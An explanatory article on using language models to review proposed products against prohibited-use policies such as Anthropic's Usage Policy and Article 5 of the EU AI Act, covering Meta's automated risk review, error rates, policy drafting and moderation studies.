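# Using language models to screen products against prohibited-use policies

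## Who screens products this way, and against which rules

Screening products with a language model means having the model judge whether a proposed product falls under a prohibited-use policy, which lists the uses that a company or a law forbids, with definitions and exceptions. AI developers write these policies for their customers, and app stores and advertising platforms write their own for the businesses that sell through them. The European Union put one into law in 2024, as Article 5 of its AI Act. Lawyers, privacy specialists and policy staff used to compare products with these policies. Some companies now have a model do the first review and often make the decision too.

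### One pass of a review

A review starts from three inputs. The instructions specify which questions the language model should answer, in what form, and what it should do when a fact is missing. The policy text contains the rules. The submission is everything the applicant (the product team, customer, developer or advertiser seeking approval) provides about the product, including form answers, documents, code and sometimes a working version. The language model and its instructions together make up the reviewer model, which compares the submission with the policy and returns a verdict with reasons. The verdict is to allow the product, reject it, or escalate it to a person.

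A software firm might want to sell call centres a tool that detects anger in employees' voices and alerts a supervisor, who can then coach them. One clause of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the rules for everyone who uses its Claude models, forbids systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The reviewer model determines that the tool infers emotions for coaching, which is neither a medical nor a safety reason. It returns a rejection that cites the clause and the sentence in the submission that triggered it. If the tool instead listened for panic in a crane operator's voice and stopped the crane, the safety exception would probably apply, and the right verdict might be to allow it. If the firm never explains what happens after an alert, the model has no basis for either verdict and should escalate the case.

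### Counting the errors

The two most important errors are missed violations (false negatives), where the review allows a prohibited product, and wrongful rejections, where it rejects a permitted one. If the model flags a permitted product and a person then clears it, the mistake wastes time and loses some goodwill, but it isn't a wrongful rejection. The counts below are for a hypothetical company with 1,000 submissions, 20 of which are actually prohibited.

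| | In fact prohibited | In fact permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (rejected or escalated) | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Allowed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of prohibited products that the reviewer flags: 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged products that are in fact prohibited: 18 of 67, or about 27%. The base rate, the share of all submissions that are in fact prohibited, is 2%, and it accounts for the poor precision. The model wrongly flags only 5% of permitted products, but there are 49 permitted products for every prohibited one. If *r* is recall, *f* the share of permitted products that the model wrongly flags and *b* the base rate, then

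precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the base rate rises to 20% and the model stays the same, precision climbs to about 82%. Precision measured on a test in which half the cases are prohibited will therefore not hold in a queue where 2% are. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because the reviewer in the table is right 94.9% of the time, while a reviewer that allowed everything would be right 98% of the time.

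Wrongful rejections are also easier to discover than missed violations, because a firm has good reason to complain when its permitted product is rejected. Nobody complains about a missed violation until the product does harm, so the company doing the screening does not know how many it has missed unless someone rechecks products that passed.

### Three settings

The clearest setting for this kind of screening is a company that reviews its own features. The applicant is the reviewer's colleague, and the company owns the documents and code and can order changes before launch. Meta, which runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is the best-documented case.

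An AI provider that reviews its customers' uses sees little of their products. Anthropic, for example, typically sees what passes through its models. Its policy covers individuals, developers who build on its models, and businesses that reach them through cloud resellers. Much of its enforcement happens after customers have access, when its Safeguards Team monitors use and may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a customer. Automatic safeguards also block some outputs immediately, although Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the policy. Customers who want those safeguards adjusted go through advance review. Security researchers can apply through a Cyber Verification Program, and a separate Life Sciences Verification Program has its own eligibility criteria. The policy does not specify whether a person or a model reads the applications, so these programmes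 are evidence that AI providers do this kind of screening, but not of how well a model does it.

Marketplaces and advertising platforms review outsiders, who are numerous, mostly unknown to the platform, and free to come back under another name. Regulators have begun to ask platforms how they handle this. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission formally asked Meta, Apple (about its App Store) and Google (about its Play store and search engine) how they keep users from finding and downloading apps that produce fake nude pictures of real people (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). In advertising, MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) carried a report in June that Meta would send more of its human review requests to language models by the end of the year. By October, the company was using a model trained to find ads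 that look harmless but that it strongly suspects of covertly leading people to illegal content (MediaPost, *Meta*, 2026). Such ads resemble product submissions more than ordinary posts do, because the violation is hidden behind the text the reviewer sees.

### Meta's Risk Review

Current and former Meta employees say the company's products need privacy reviews because of its 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission over its handling of personal information. For years, human assessors did nearly all of the reviewing. They asked whether a feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content, and no update went out to billions of users until they had approved it.

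In May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025) used internal company documents to describe a different procedure in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, then receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met them. People still review some projects by hand, for instance where the risks are new or the team wants more feedback, but manual review is no longer the default and the product team decides whether to have it. According to the documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of risk assessments. The documents also show that the company was considering automation in the sensitive areas of AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", Meta's term for matters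 such as violent content and falsehoods.

The plan has a model take over the judgement and has the applicant take over both certifying and deciding whether to escalate. A company could make either change without the other. The sharpest criticism Allyn and Bond collected is about the second change. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that few product managers or engineers are privacy experts, and that privacy is not what the company mainly evaluates them on. The reporters add that Meta does evaluate its product teams on launch speed, among other measures. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments of this kind had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. A former executive expected that launching products faster and with less opposition would create higher risks. Another former employee thought the plan was almost self-defeating because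 outside scrutiny of each new Meta product regularly turns up problems the company should have taken more seriously. Krieger still saw room to streamline the reviews through automation, up to a point. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, thought automated flagging could cut duplicated effort, provided that people check the system.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a list of candidate areas that includes youth risk, unless Meta meant the low-risk cases within each area. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and user data in the European Union, so users there might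 see less of the change.

In September, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, raised a broader objection. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argued that assessing a product's risks requires understanding its social setting, including who uses it and whom it affects, as well as its technical structure. Their example is Facebook's advertising system, which once let advertisers target housing ads at particular racial groups. They also argued that, because AI replicates patterns, a model trained on Meta's past assessments would learn the company's past threshold for approval, including the approvals behind chatbots that held sexual conversations with children, and would miss new kinds of risk altogether.

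How much of this applies depends on how Meta built the system and what Meta uses it for. A model that receives a written rule in its instructions does not have to learn the threshold from old approvals. If the company also gives it old decisions as examples, the objection applies in full. The claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too sweeping, but finding a harm that nobody has listed is a more open-ended job than checking a submission against a list of forbidden uses. Meta's review includes both. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also argue that the company's leadership sets the policy and remains responsible for it, which would be true however good the model became. They want regulators to require outside risk assessments, and companies to publish them.

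Meta published its own fuller account in March 2026, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product. Protti writes that the company does tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. He says the AI system fills in parts of the intake documents in advance, brings up the legal requirements that apply, and scans proposals while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases, he says, AI does "a first pass", while experts double-check its accuracy, provide ongoing oversight and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases.

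That sounds more cautious than the 2025 documents, but it may describe either a real change or the same system in kinder words. Protti does not specify whether experts check every verdict or only a sample, and the stated goal of a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default" is close to what NPR's documents described. The account also gives no figures for recall, precision or how often the experts overrule the model. At the rates in the invented table above, 20,000 reviews a year would let 40 prohibited products through, and outsiders cannot tell whether Meta does better or worse than that. If the system makes a mistake when it describes a product in a pre-filled form, that mistake can also carry over into its judgement of the product.

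### What a provider's usage policy contains

Anthropic's current policy prohibits certain uses for everyone under its universal standards. It allows a set of high-risk uses only under certain conditions, and has further guidelines for public-facing chatbots, products for minors, AI agents and software in the company's directories.

Many of the universal prohibitions concern conduct, such as phishing or incitement to violence. Others describe whole kinds of product, and a product reviewer meets these most often. They include software for targeting weapons, tools designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, and any product that uses "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The bans have important exceptions. A tool that looks for security holes is acceptable on systems whose owner has authorised the search, and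 tracking people is acceptable where they have agreed to it, as with fraud detection on a bank account. Anthropic may also write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers, so the public text does not always show what a given customer may do.

The high-risk layer permits a tool that ranks job candidates if a qualified person with authority to change the ranking reviews it before anyone acts on it, and if the candidates are told that AI was used. A tool that recommends whether to release a prisoner early looks similar but is forbidden, because the universal standards rule out suggestions as well as decisions in criminal justice. A model reviewing products under this policy has to tell the two apart, and it will often need to attach conditions when it allows a product.

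### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits companies from placing certain AI systems on the EU market, putting them into service or using them. It can apply to firms outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems or the systems' outputs. *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the eight practices originally prohibited and the one added in 2026. Anthropic's policy covers many of the same practices, with different limits.

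| Subject | Anthropic's policy forbids | Article 5 forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions in any setting, except for medical or safety reasons | Inferring emotions at work or in education, with the same exceptions |
| Manipulation | Products that impair decision-making by subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Such techniques where significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
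| Vulnerable people | Deceptive or abusive practices that exploit age, disability or social or economic situation | Exploiting the same vulnerabilities to manipulate people, where significant harm is likely |
| Social scoring | Rating trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | Scoring that leads to detrimental treatment |
| Biometric categories | Inferring race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or orientation | The same inferences |
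| Policing | Predictive policing; decisions or suggestions in criminal justice | Profiling for predictive policing; live biometric identification in public spaces, with exemptions |
| Faces | Facial recognition that tracks people without consent | Bulk scraping of facial images for recognition databases |
| Intimate images and child abuse material | Creating either, including tools designed to make non-consensual intimate images | Systems that generate either, under conditions set in 2026 |

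A product can get different verdicts under Anthropic's policy and Article 5, even where their headings match. A camera that reads shoppers' moods would break Anthropic's emotion clause but not Article 5's, which covers only workplaces and education (the Act may still class the camera as high-risk, which brings duties but no ban). Software that scores the mood of employees' typed messages would also escape Article 5. Latham & Watkins explain that the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, a limit Anthropic's clause does not have. Anthropic's manipulation clause also lacks the requirement of significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, found in the Article 5 clause that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces.

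The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July, added two practices to the list: systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban on selling such a system applies if generating the material is its intended purpose. It also applies if the system's design makes that a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and the seller has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The ban on use is narrower and covers only use for the purpose of making the material. A seller can therefore breach the law by selling an image generator that a customer may lawfully use to make landscapes.

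The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Latham & Watkins date the penalties regime to 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says the rules on enforcement start on 2 August 2026 and adds that member states were still designating their authorities in May of that year. The provisions on fines probably took effect a year before the rules under which authorities investigate. The two new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, and national authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce them. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

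Only new legislation can change Article 5, although the Commission reviews the list every year. When the Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to amend it, but fourteen months later the legislature had done so. A reviewer model that still uses the 2024 text will miss both new practices. The guidance is also changing. The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on the day they took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Its 2025 guidelines on the older practices are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, calls for assessing each system in its specific situation.

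### Why a product is harder to judge than a post

A product may not exist yet when it is submitted for screening, whereas a social media moderator can usually see the whole post. Meta's system, for example, scans proposals before the testing stage, so it judges what engineers intend to build, which may differ from what they eventually build.

Products are also hard to screen because the rules often depend on purpose. The same voice analysis is forbidden for coaching staff but allowed for preventing accidents, and an intrusion tool is acceptable only with the system owner's permission. A reviewer cannot tell from the code what the product will be used for or whether the owner has agreed. Under the 2026 amendment, whether a product is allowed also depends on what strangers could foreseeably do with it and whether the seller's safeguards would stop them, which a reviewer can hardly determine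 without testing the product.

Most of the facts about a product come from someone who wants it approved. That person may lie, and even an honest team under pressure to launch will describe its product in the most favourable terms it believes, so "a wellbeing dashboard for managers" may be emotion recognition in the workplace. Content moderators, by contrast, seldom have to rely on a description written by the post's author.

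Researchers have tested language models on posts and advertisements far more often than on product submissions. A good score on posts is evidence that a model can apply a written rule to a complete text, but only weak evidence that it will notice when a form omits the decisive fact. A correct verdict can also become wrong, because products change after approval. Latham & Watkins advise companies to revisit their classifications regularly, since a system may learn manipulative behaviour that nobody designed into it.

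## Writing the policy so that a model can apply it

Legislators and company lawyers write prohibitions for people who can look up a definition, remember why the rule exists and ask a colleague when they are unsure. A reviewer model has the text in its instructions and what it learned in training, and it will use the latter to fill gaps in the former. Each clause therefore needs a working version that lists the conditions that must all be met, defines each term, states the exceptions, describes the evidence that shows whether each condition is met, gives some examples, and tells the model what to do in cases the clause does not cover.

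Suppose the firm from the previous section wants to sell its call-centre tool in the European Union as a feature that analyses the pitch, pace and loudness of agents' voices, infers their moods and shows the results to their supervisors. The relevant clause is Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, which bans emotion recognition at work and in education.

### Splitting the clause into elements

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions that must all hold for this ban to apply. Someone must sell the AI system, put it into service or use it. The system must infer emotions. It must do so in a workplace or an educational institution, and the reason must not be medical or safety-related. The last condition is an exception, and it is better to write it separately so that the applicant has to show that it applies.

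These four conditions omit the limit to biometric data, which Article 5(1)(f) does not mention either. The Commission takes that limit from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, in Article 3(39). A model that received only the clause would have no textual reason to check for it. The working version therefore reads:

banned = (sold, put into service or used) AND (infers emotions) AND (from biometric data) AND (at work or in education) AND NOT (for medical or safety reasons)

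| Element | Meaning | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale, service or use | The firm supplies the system in the EU, or someone uses it there | Launch plan, list of countries, customer contracts |
| Emotion | Feelings such as anger or satisfaction, under any name; pain and fatigue do not count | Every label or score the system can output |
| Biometric data | Voice, face, gestures, gait, heartbeat or typing rhythm, but not the content of a text | Input specification: audio or transcript |
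| Work or education | Employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and students, on site or online | Whose voice the system analyses, and why they are on the call |
| Medical or safety reason | Therapy with a certified medical device, or protection of life and health | Device certificate, description of the danger, list of who receives the data |

The call-centre feature meets all four requirements, and nothing in its description suggests a medical or safety reason, so the verdict is to reject it. The Commission's example of a banned system is almost the same, a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. Bundesnetzagentur uses that example too.

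The reviewer model should be able to answer yes, no or unclear for each element. A well-supported "no" on any requirement takes the product outside this clause. If the answer to all four requirements is yes and no exception applies, the product is rejected. For any other combination, the reviewer needs another fact or a person's judgement.

The "unclear" answer matters because when a product must meet every requirement to be banned, errors are more likely to cause missed violations than wrongful rejections. If a model judges each of the five requirements correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right for only 77% of banned products (0.95 to the fifth power). It gets at least one wrong for the rest, which is enough to let them through. A permitted product that fails only one requirement is wrongly rejected only about 4% of the time. One model's errors probably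 cluster, so it would miss fewer violations than this, but the imbalance would remain. A simple precaution is to make the model quote the fact behind every "no" and to count a "no" without a quotation as "unclear".

### Defining the terms

The firm calls its output "mood", a word that Article 5(1)(f) does not use. The European Commission wants "emotion" read widely and warns that a firm cannot escape the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish mood from emotion, so it is unclear whether the ban covers mood detection. The policy writer can remove most of that doubt by defining emotion in terms of the system's outputs. A feature that can return "angry", "frustrated" or "content" would then count as inferring emotions, whatever the sales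 material calls them.

The meaning of "biometric data" is a more serious dispute, because it could decide whether the call-centre feature is banned. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, data count as biometric only if they allow or confirm the identification of a particular person. The AI Act's definition lacks that condition, and the Commission applies the Act's definition. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under recital 14 of the Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. A feature can detect frustration in a voice without being able to identify the speaker, so it might escape the ban under the GDPR's definition. There is some precedent for treating voices that way. In a 2022 case, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls, but treated the voice data as ordinary personal data.

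The sensible course is to follow the Commission and mark the definition in the policy as an interpretation. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the Court took the narrower view, the company would need to know which past verdicts depended on the wider one.

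### Listing the exceptions, and changing the product

The European Commission interprets the medical and safety exception narrowly. It limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with the EU's CE mark and excludes general monitoring of stress, burnout, motivation or job satisfaction, so a firm with a rejected product can't qualify by arguing that supervisors who spot unhappy agents can look after their health. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. An employer may measure stress where a lapse would be dangerous, for instance among people who handle dangerous chemicals, but may not use the data to assess their performance. The employer must also show an explicit need and consider whether something less intrusive would work.

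Small changes to the feature can still take it outside the ban:

| Version of the feature | Result under Article 5(1)(f) | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Infers agents' anger from their voices and tells supervisors | Banned | Every element holds |
| Analyses only customers' voices | Outside the ban | The customers are not there as workers |
| Scores a transcript of what agents said | Outside the ban | The content of a text is not biometric data |
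| Reports that an agent raised their voice | Outside the ban | It infers no emotion |
| Infers from the raised voice that the agent is angry | Banned | The inference is back |
| Detects fatigue and suggests a break | Outside the ban | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Looks for signs of burnout | Banned | General wellbeing is not a medical reason |
| Helps agents train, with no effect on their jobs | Outside the ban, on conditions | The Commission's allowance for personal training |

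The customer and transcript versions would still violate Anthropic's broader clause on emotion inference. The working policy therefore needs a separate entry for each source of rules, so that the model does not apply one source's exceptions to another's rules.

The customer version also requires knowing whether the system receives the agent's voice, which a form may not cover. If the system receives one mixed recording of the call, it will analyse the agent as well as the customer. For some systems outside the ban, such as those that look for aggression in a stadium crowd, the Commission tolerates incidental analysis of staff if they are not the target and the operator protects them from adverse effects. For customer monitoring, it offers only a brief remark about not tracking employees, which the Future of Privacy Forum finds superficial. The evidence to request is the audio routing and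 proof that supervisors can't see any score for the agent.

The allowance for training is the hardest to apply because Article 5(1)(f) does not mention it. The European Commission accepts emotion recognition for personal training if the results do not reach those responsible for human resources, cannot influence assessment or promotion, and have no effect on the work relationship. Most of these conditions depend on what the call centre does after buying the software. The seller can show that supervisors' accounts have no access to the results, and the policy should require at least that, but no document submitted before launch can prove that a manager will never see the results on an agent's screen.

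### Examples, and cases the policy does not cover

The table's rows can go into the policy almost unchanged. The first is a clear example. The customer and transcript versions are near misses, products that look banned but lack one identifiable element of the prohibition. A near miss illustrates the boundary best when it differs from a banned product only in that element and the policy names the difference. An obviously harmless product, such as a scheduling tool, would not help the model locate the boundary.

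Examples will not cover every case, so the policy needs an instruction for the rest that distinguishes a missing fact from a missing rule. If the submission does not specify whether the system uses audio or transcripts, the model should name that fact and return the case or escalate it. Asking the applicant more questions will not help when the facts are complete but no rule settles the case.

A version that predicts from agents' voices who is about to resign would be such a case. Article 5(1)(f) mentions emotions, while the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers emotions and intentions. The European Commission reads the ban as covering both, and so does the Dutch data protection authority, but the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the wording may leave intentions out. It also finds no clear answer for a transcription tool that can infer emotions as a secondary function. In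 such cases the model should escalate, name the nearest clause and state what the clause leaves open. It should not allow the product because no clause matches exactly, or reject it because it resembles something banned. (Some terms, such as "significant harm", stay vague however carefully anyone drafts, and they need a procedure for borderline cases.)

### Labels, rationale and rules

All this drafting takes a lot of work, and the best evidence on whether it is worth it comes from a study of social media posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected four sets of 1,000 posts from Bluesky: a random set, posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers labelled each post by hand, and a third settled most of the remaining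 disagreements.

They then divided Bluesky's policy into three parts. The labels were one-sentence descriptions of each category, 242 words in all. The rationale was the platform's community guidelines, 1,574 words on its principles and the expression it protects. The detailed rules, 1,198 words long, described what each label covers and its exceptions. A dozen general-purpose models judged the posts using the labels alone, the labels and rationale, the labels and rules, and all three parts together.

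The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision *p* and recall *r* as 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*) and is high only when both are. On the random posts, models flagged most when they had only the labels, far more often than the human annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. The rationale helped less, though the Qwen models gained from it, and adding it to the rules sometimes pushed flagging up slightly. With the whole policy, the results on the random posts were:

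| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The annotators found violations in 27 of the 1,000 random posts (2.7%). The precision and recall imply that Gemini flagged about 3% of the posts and GPT-5.6 about 5%. The ranking of the models deserves little weight, because with so few violations a single post changes recall by almost four points. The effect of the rules is better supported, since it appeared in all the models and, more weakly, on the unlabelled posts that resembled harmful ones. The extra text made hardly any difference on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Detail seems to matter most where violations are rare or borderline, and violations in product submissions are often both.

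The human annotation supports the same conclusion. The two annotators began with Bluesky's official definitions and had to write their own codebook of decision rules for edge cases. Even so, they initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than they finally judged harmful.

F1 alone doesn't show how many violations a model misses, which matters more for products than for posts. In a second arm, Majumdar and colleagues gave models the labels and ten typical past decisions for each label, without the rationale or the rules. Gemini's F1 was almost unchanged, at 0.59. Gemma 4's F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47, but its recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92, and GPT-5.6's recall rose from 0.58 to 0.88. The full written policy had made those two models more selective, so they missed more violations. A company that fears missed violations more than extra work for its human reviewers might accept a lower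 F1 in exchange for higher recall. It could instead keep the rules and make the exceptions harder to claim, which is another reason to require evidence for them.

Models also disagreed over exceptions. When Gemma 4 labeled a post rude and Qwen3.5 labeled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers judged these cases and agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. A product policy can prevent some of this disagreement by requiring the model to answer two questions separately, first whether the definition fits and then whether an exception applies.

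When asked for the passages behind each decision on the already labelled posts, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules and Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. These figures are weak grounds for deleting the uncited rules, because many of the policy's rules concerned matters such as copyright or fraud, which had no label of their own. The models also chose their quotations after deciding, so the quotations may not show what influenced the decision.

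The experiment did not test rules and examples together, as a product policy would normally use them. It did show that the choice of examples matters. Replacing typical examples with the past decisions most similar to each post raised the share of harmless posts that models flagged from 13.6% to 28.7%, averaged over ten models. The models seem to have flagged posts just for closely resembling a violation, which is a reason to explain each near miss as well as label it. Building a library of precedents raises the same problem on a larger scale.

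### Letting a model draft the policy

A model can also write some of the policy's detail. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a one-sentence definition of a forbidden category. It searches the web for edge cases and boundaries, extracts short rules from what it finds, merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and sorts the rules into sections. It then checks the sections for gaps and searches again.

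The researchers tested the drafts by having two small models use them to classify texts from an OpenAI test set covering five kinds of harm. Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 of 0.752 with only the one-sentence definition and 0.792 with the drafted policy. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.810 and 0.831. Qwen's score on harassment rose from 0.670 to 0.752, but two of the ten scores across both models fell by less than 0.01. Given six randomly chosen examples instead of a policy, the models did worse than with the single sentence, averaging 0.707 for Llama and 0.741 for Qwen. Both models are small and date from 2024, so a current reviewer model might gain less from the extra text, or make better use of it.

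A second test was closer to product review, because it used advertisements and compared the drafts with a policy written by experts. Wu and colleagues removed one section of the expert policy at a time and replaced it with a drafted one. Averaged over four sections, with one answer per advertisement, F1 was about 0.68 without the section, 0.75 with the draft and 0.85 with the experts' text, so the draft gave a little under half the improvement that the experts' text did. On exploitative advertisements, the draft scored 0.908 and the experts' text 0.920. On financial claims, the scores were 0.597 and 0.833. The researchers attribute this larger gap to company-specific compliance language and disclaimers that are hard to find on the open web.

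A company's prohibited-use policy has similar parts, such as promises to regulators, contract terms and past decisions about acceptable risk, which a web search won't find. For Article 5, the source is public and the company cannot change it, so it is safer to have a model draft definitions and examples from the Act and the guidelines, with a paragraph reference for each, and have a lawyer check them. In the Bluesky experiment, the researchers likewise had Claude Sonnet write many of the detailed rules from the documentation of Hive, the company whose image classifier Bluesky uses. Part of the benefit of the rules therefore came from text that a model had drafted from a good source.

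Shortening a drafted policy can make screening less accurate, though the results are mixed. When the researchers compressed their four drafted sections, F1 fell on three of them with a single answer per advertisement. With a majority vote over several answers, F1 fell on one section and rose on two. The researchers suspect that compression removes rare qualifiers that decide borderline cases. For the call-centre feature, that qualifier would be "biometric", and without it every transcript tool would violate the policy.

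### Advice from 2024, checked against newer results

Practitioners gave advice on this before anyone had run such experiments. In January 2024, Willner and Chakrabarti offered six tips in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*. They drew on their own trials, for which they reported no measurements, and on their experience running trust and safety at OpenAI and civic integrity at Meta. They recommended formatting the policy with headings, lists and bold type, ordering the categories deliberately, and telling the model to reason step by step. They also recommended defining key concepts once and reusing them, splitting broad categories into narrow ones, and listing what each category excludes as well as what it includes, usually with the exclusions first.

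The advice on definitions, narrow categories and exclusions has held up well. The warning that a model without a list of protected groups will overlook some and invent others applies equally to a model without a definition of "workplace". The detailed rules in the Bluesky experiment, which were largely lists of inclusions and exclusions, helped every model. No comparable result supports or refutes the advice on formatting. Many current models reason before answering without being told to, so a general instruction to think step by step probably adds little, but the policy's author still has to set the order of the legal questions.

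A product reviewer should check every relevant clause before combining the answers, which means changing Willner and Chakrabarti's advice on order. They describe categories as a series of sieves in which a text stops at the first one it fits. They usually put permitted content first because most content is permitted, but suggest moving a category up if missing it would have serious consequences. A product, however, can breach several clauses at once, and a flattering description can make it fit a permitted category before the reviewer reaches the prohibited ones.

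Their cautions have held up least well. They found that models tended to "lose the plot" in longer instructions, and they considered models too slow and expensive for moderation at scale. In the 2026 experiment, results generally improved as the policy grew to about 3,000 words. Judging all 4,000 posts with the full policy cost $41 with Gemini and $63 with GPT-5.6, or between one and two cents a post. A product submission is much longer than a post, but a company reviews far fewer of them. Length may still become a problem at some point. Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in Meta's moderation policy but did not test a policy of that size.

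### Rules that a program can execute

Since the working version of Article 5(1)(f) is already a logical formula, a company could apply it with an ordinary program. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis did this for the eight original prohibitions in *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act*. They describe each product as a set of linked facts, such as its domain, purpose, capability, data, the people it analyses and where it is used. They test the description with SHACL, a standard language for checking whether data meet constraints, or with N3, which expresses the same test as an if-then rule. SHACL reports only failures, so they wrote each prohibition in reverse, as a constraint that a lawful product satisfies. A product that fails gets a message citing the clause.

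Rules of this kind give the same answer every time, anyone can inspect them, and their omissions are easy to find. In the table that Golpayegani and colleagues provide for Article 5(1)(f), the capability is emotion recognition, the domain is employment or education, the place is a workplace or educational institution, and the data can be of any kind. The Act's prohibition covers only emotion recognition from biometric data, and the rule keeps that limit only if whoever describes the product already uses "emotion recognition" in the Act's technical sense. Otherwise the rule would ban the transcript version of the call-centre feature. The table also omits the exceptions, which Golpayegani and colleagues leave to future work, so the rule would ban a system that monitors stress among people handling dangerous chemicals. A program lacks the background knowledge to detect either mistake. A language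 model given the same incomplete rule in prose might detect them, or it might add an exception of its own.

A programmer can fix both omissions by adding a field for biometric data and another for the claimed exception. Harm is much harder to encode. The bans on manipulation, on exploiting vulnerable people and on social scoring depend on what a system does to people, and Golpayegani and colleagues accept that only a risk assessment involving both legal interpretation and technical analysis can establish this. They treat distorted behaviour as a consequence rather than a purpose, because companies rarely declare that they intend to distort behaviour. Their coded rule for manipulation requires harm of "extremely high severity", whereas the Act requires "significant harm". A system that caused significant but not extreme harm would pass the program's check and could still break the law.

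In the call-centre case, the type of input and the system's possible outputs are easy to encode. A program can also store a yes or no for whether monitoring is strictly necessary, whether a less intrusive method exists and whether training results will affect someone's job, but a person or a model has to make those judgements first.

That suggests having the model decide whether each element is present, with a supporting quotation from the submission, and having a short program combine the answers. Golpayegani and colleagues propose something similar for describing large numbers of products, with safeguards against invented facts. The program would prevent the model from finding every element present and then allowing the product anyway. It would not correct a wrong answer about an element. If the model mistakes an audio feed for a transcript, the program will clear the call-centre feature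 every time.

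## Gathering the facts about a product

The working policy lists the facts that decide the verdict on the call-centre tool, such as whether it receives audio or transcripts, but the reviewer model still has to find them. The model can work from a form, the applicant's description, technical documents or source code, read the firm's website, or try the product.

### What each kind of evidence can show

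| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show | Cost | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | An answer to every question the policy raises | Whether the answers are true; anything the form omits | Minutes of the applicant's time | From the first idea |
| Free-text description | Purpose, users and setting | Facts the applicant did not think relevant | Minutes, plus follow-up questions | From the first idea |
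| Technical documents | Inputs, outputs, data flows, access rights | Whether engineers built what the documents describe | Little if they exist, days of writing if not | From the design stage |
| Source code | Which data the program collects, stores and displays | Why a customer wants it; what an outside service does with the data | Access, confidentiality terms and careful reading | During development |
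| Public website | What the firm promises its buyers | Features it does not advertise | Almost nothing | Usually from launch |
| Tests | What the product does with the inputs tried | What it does with other inputs; what customers use it for | Test accounts, test cases and someone to judge the results | Once a version runs |

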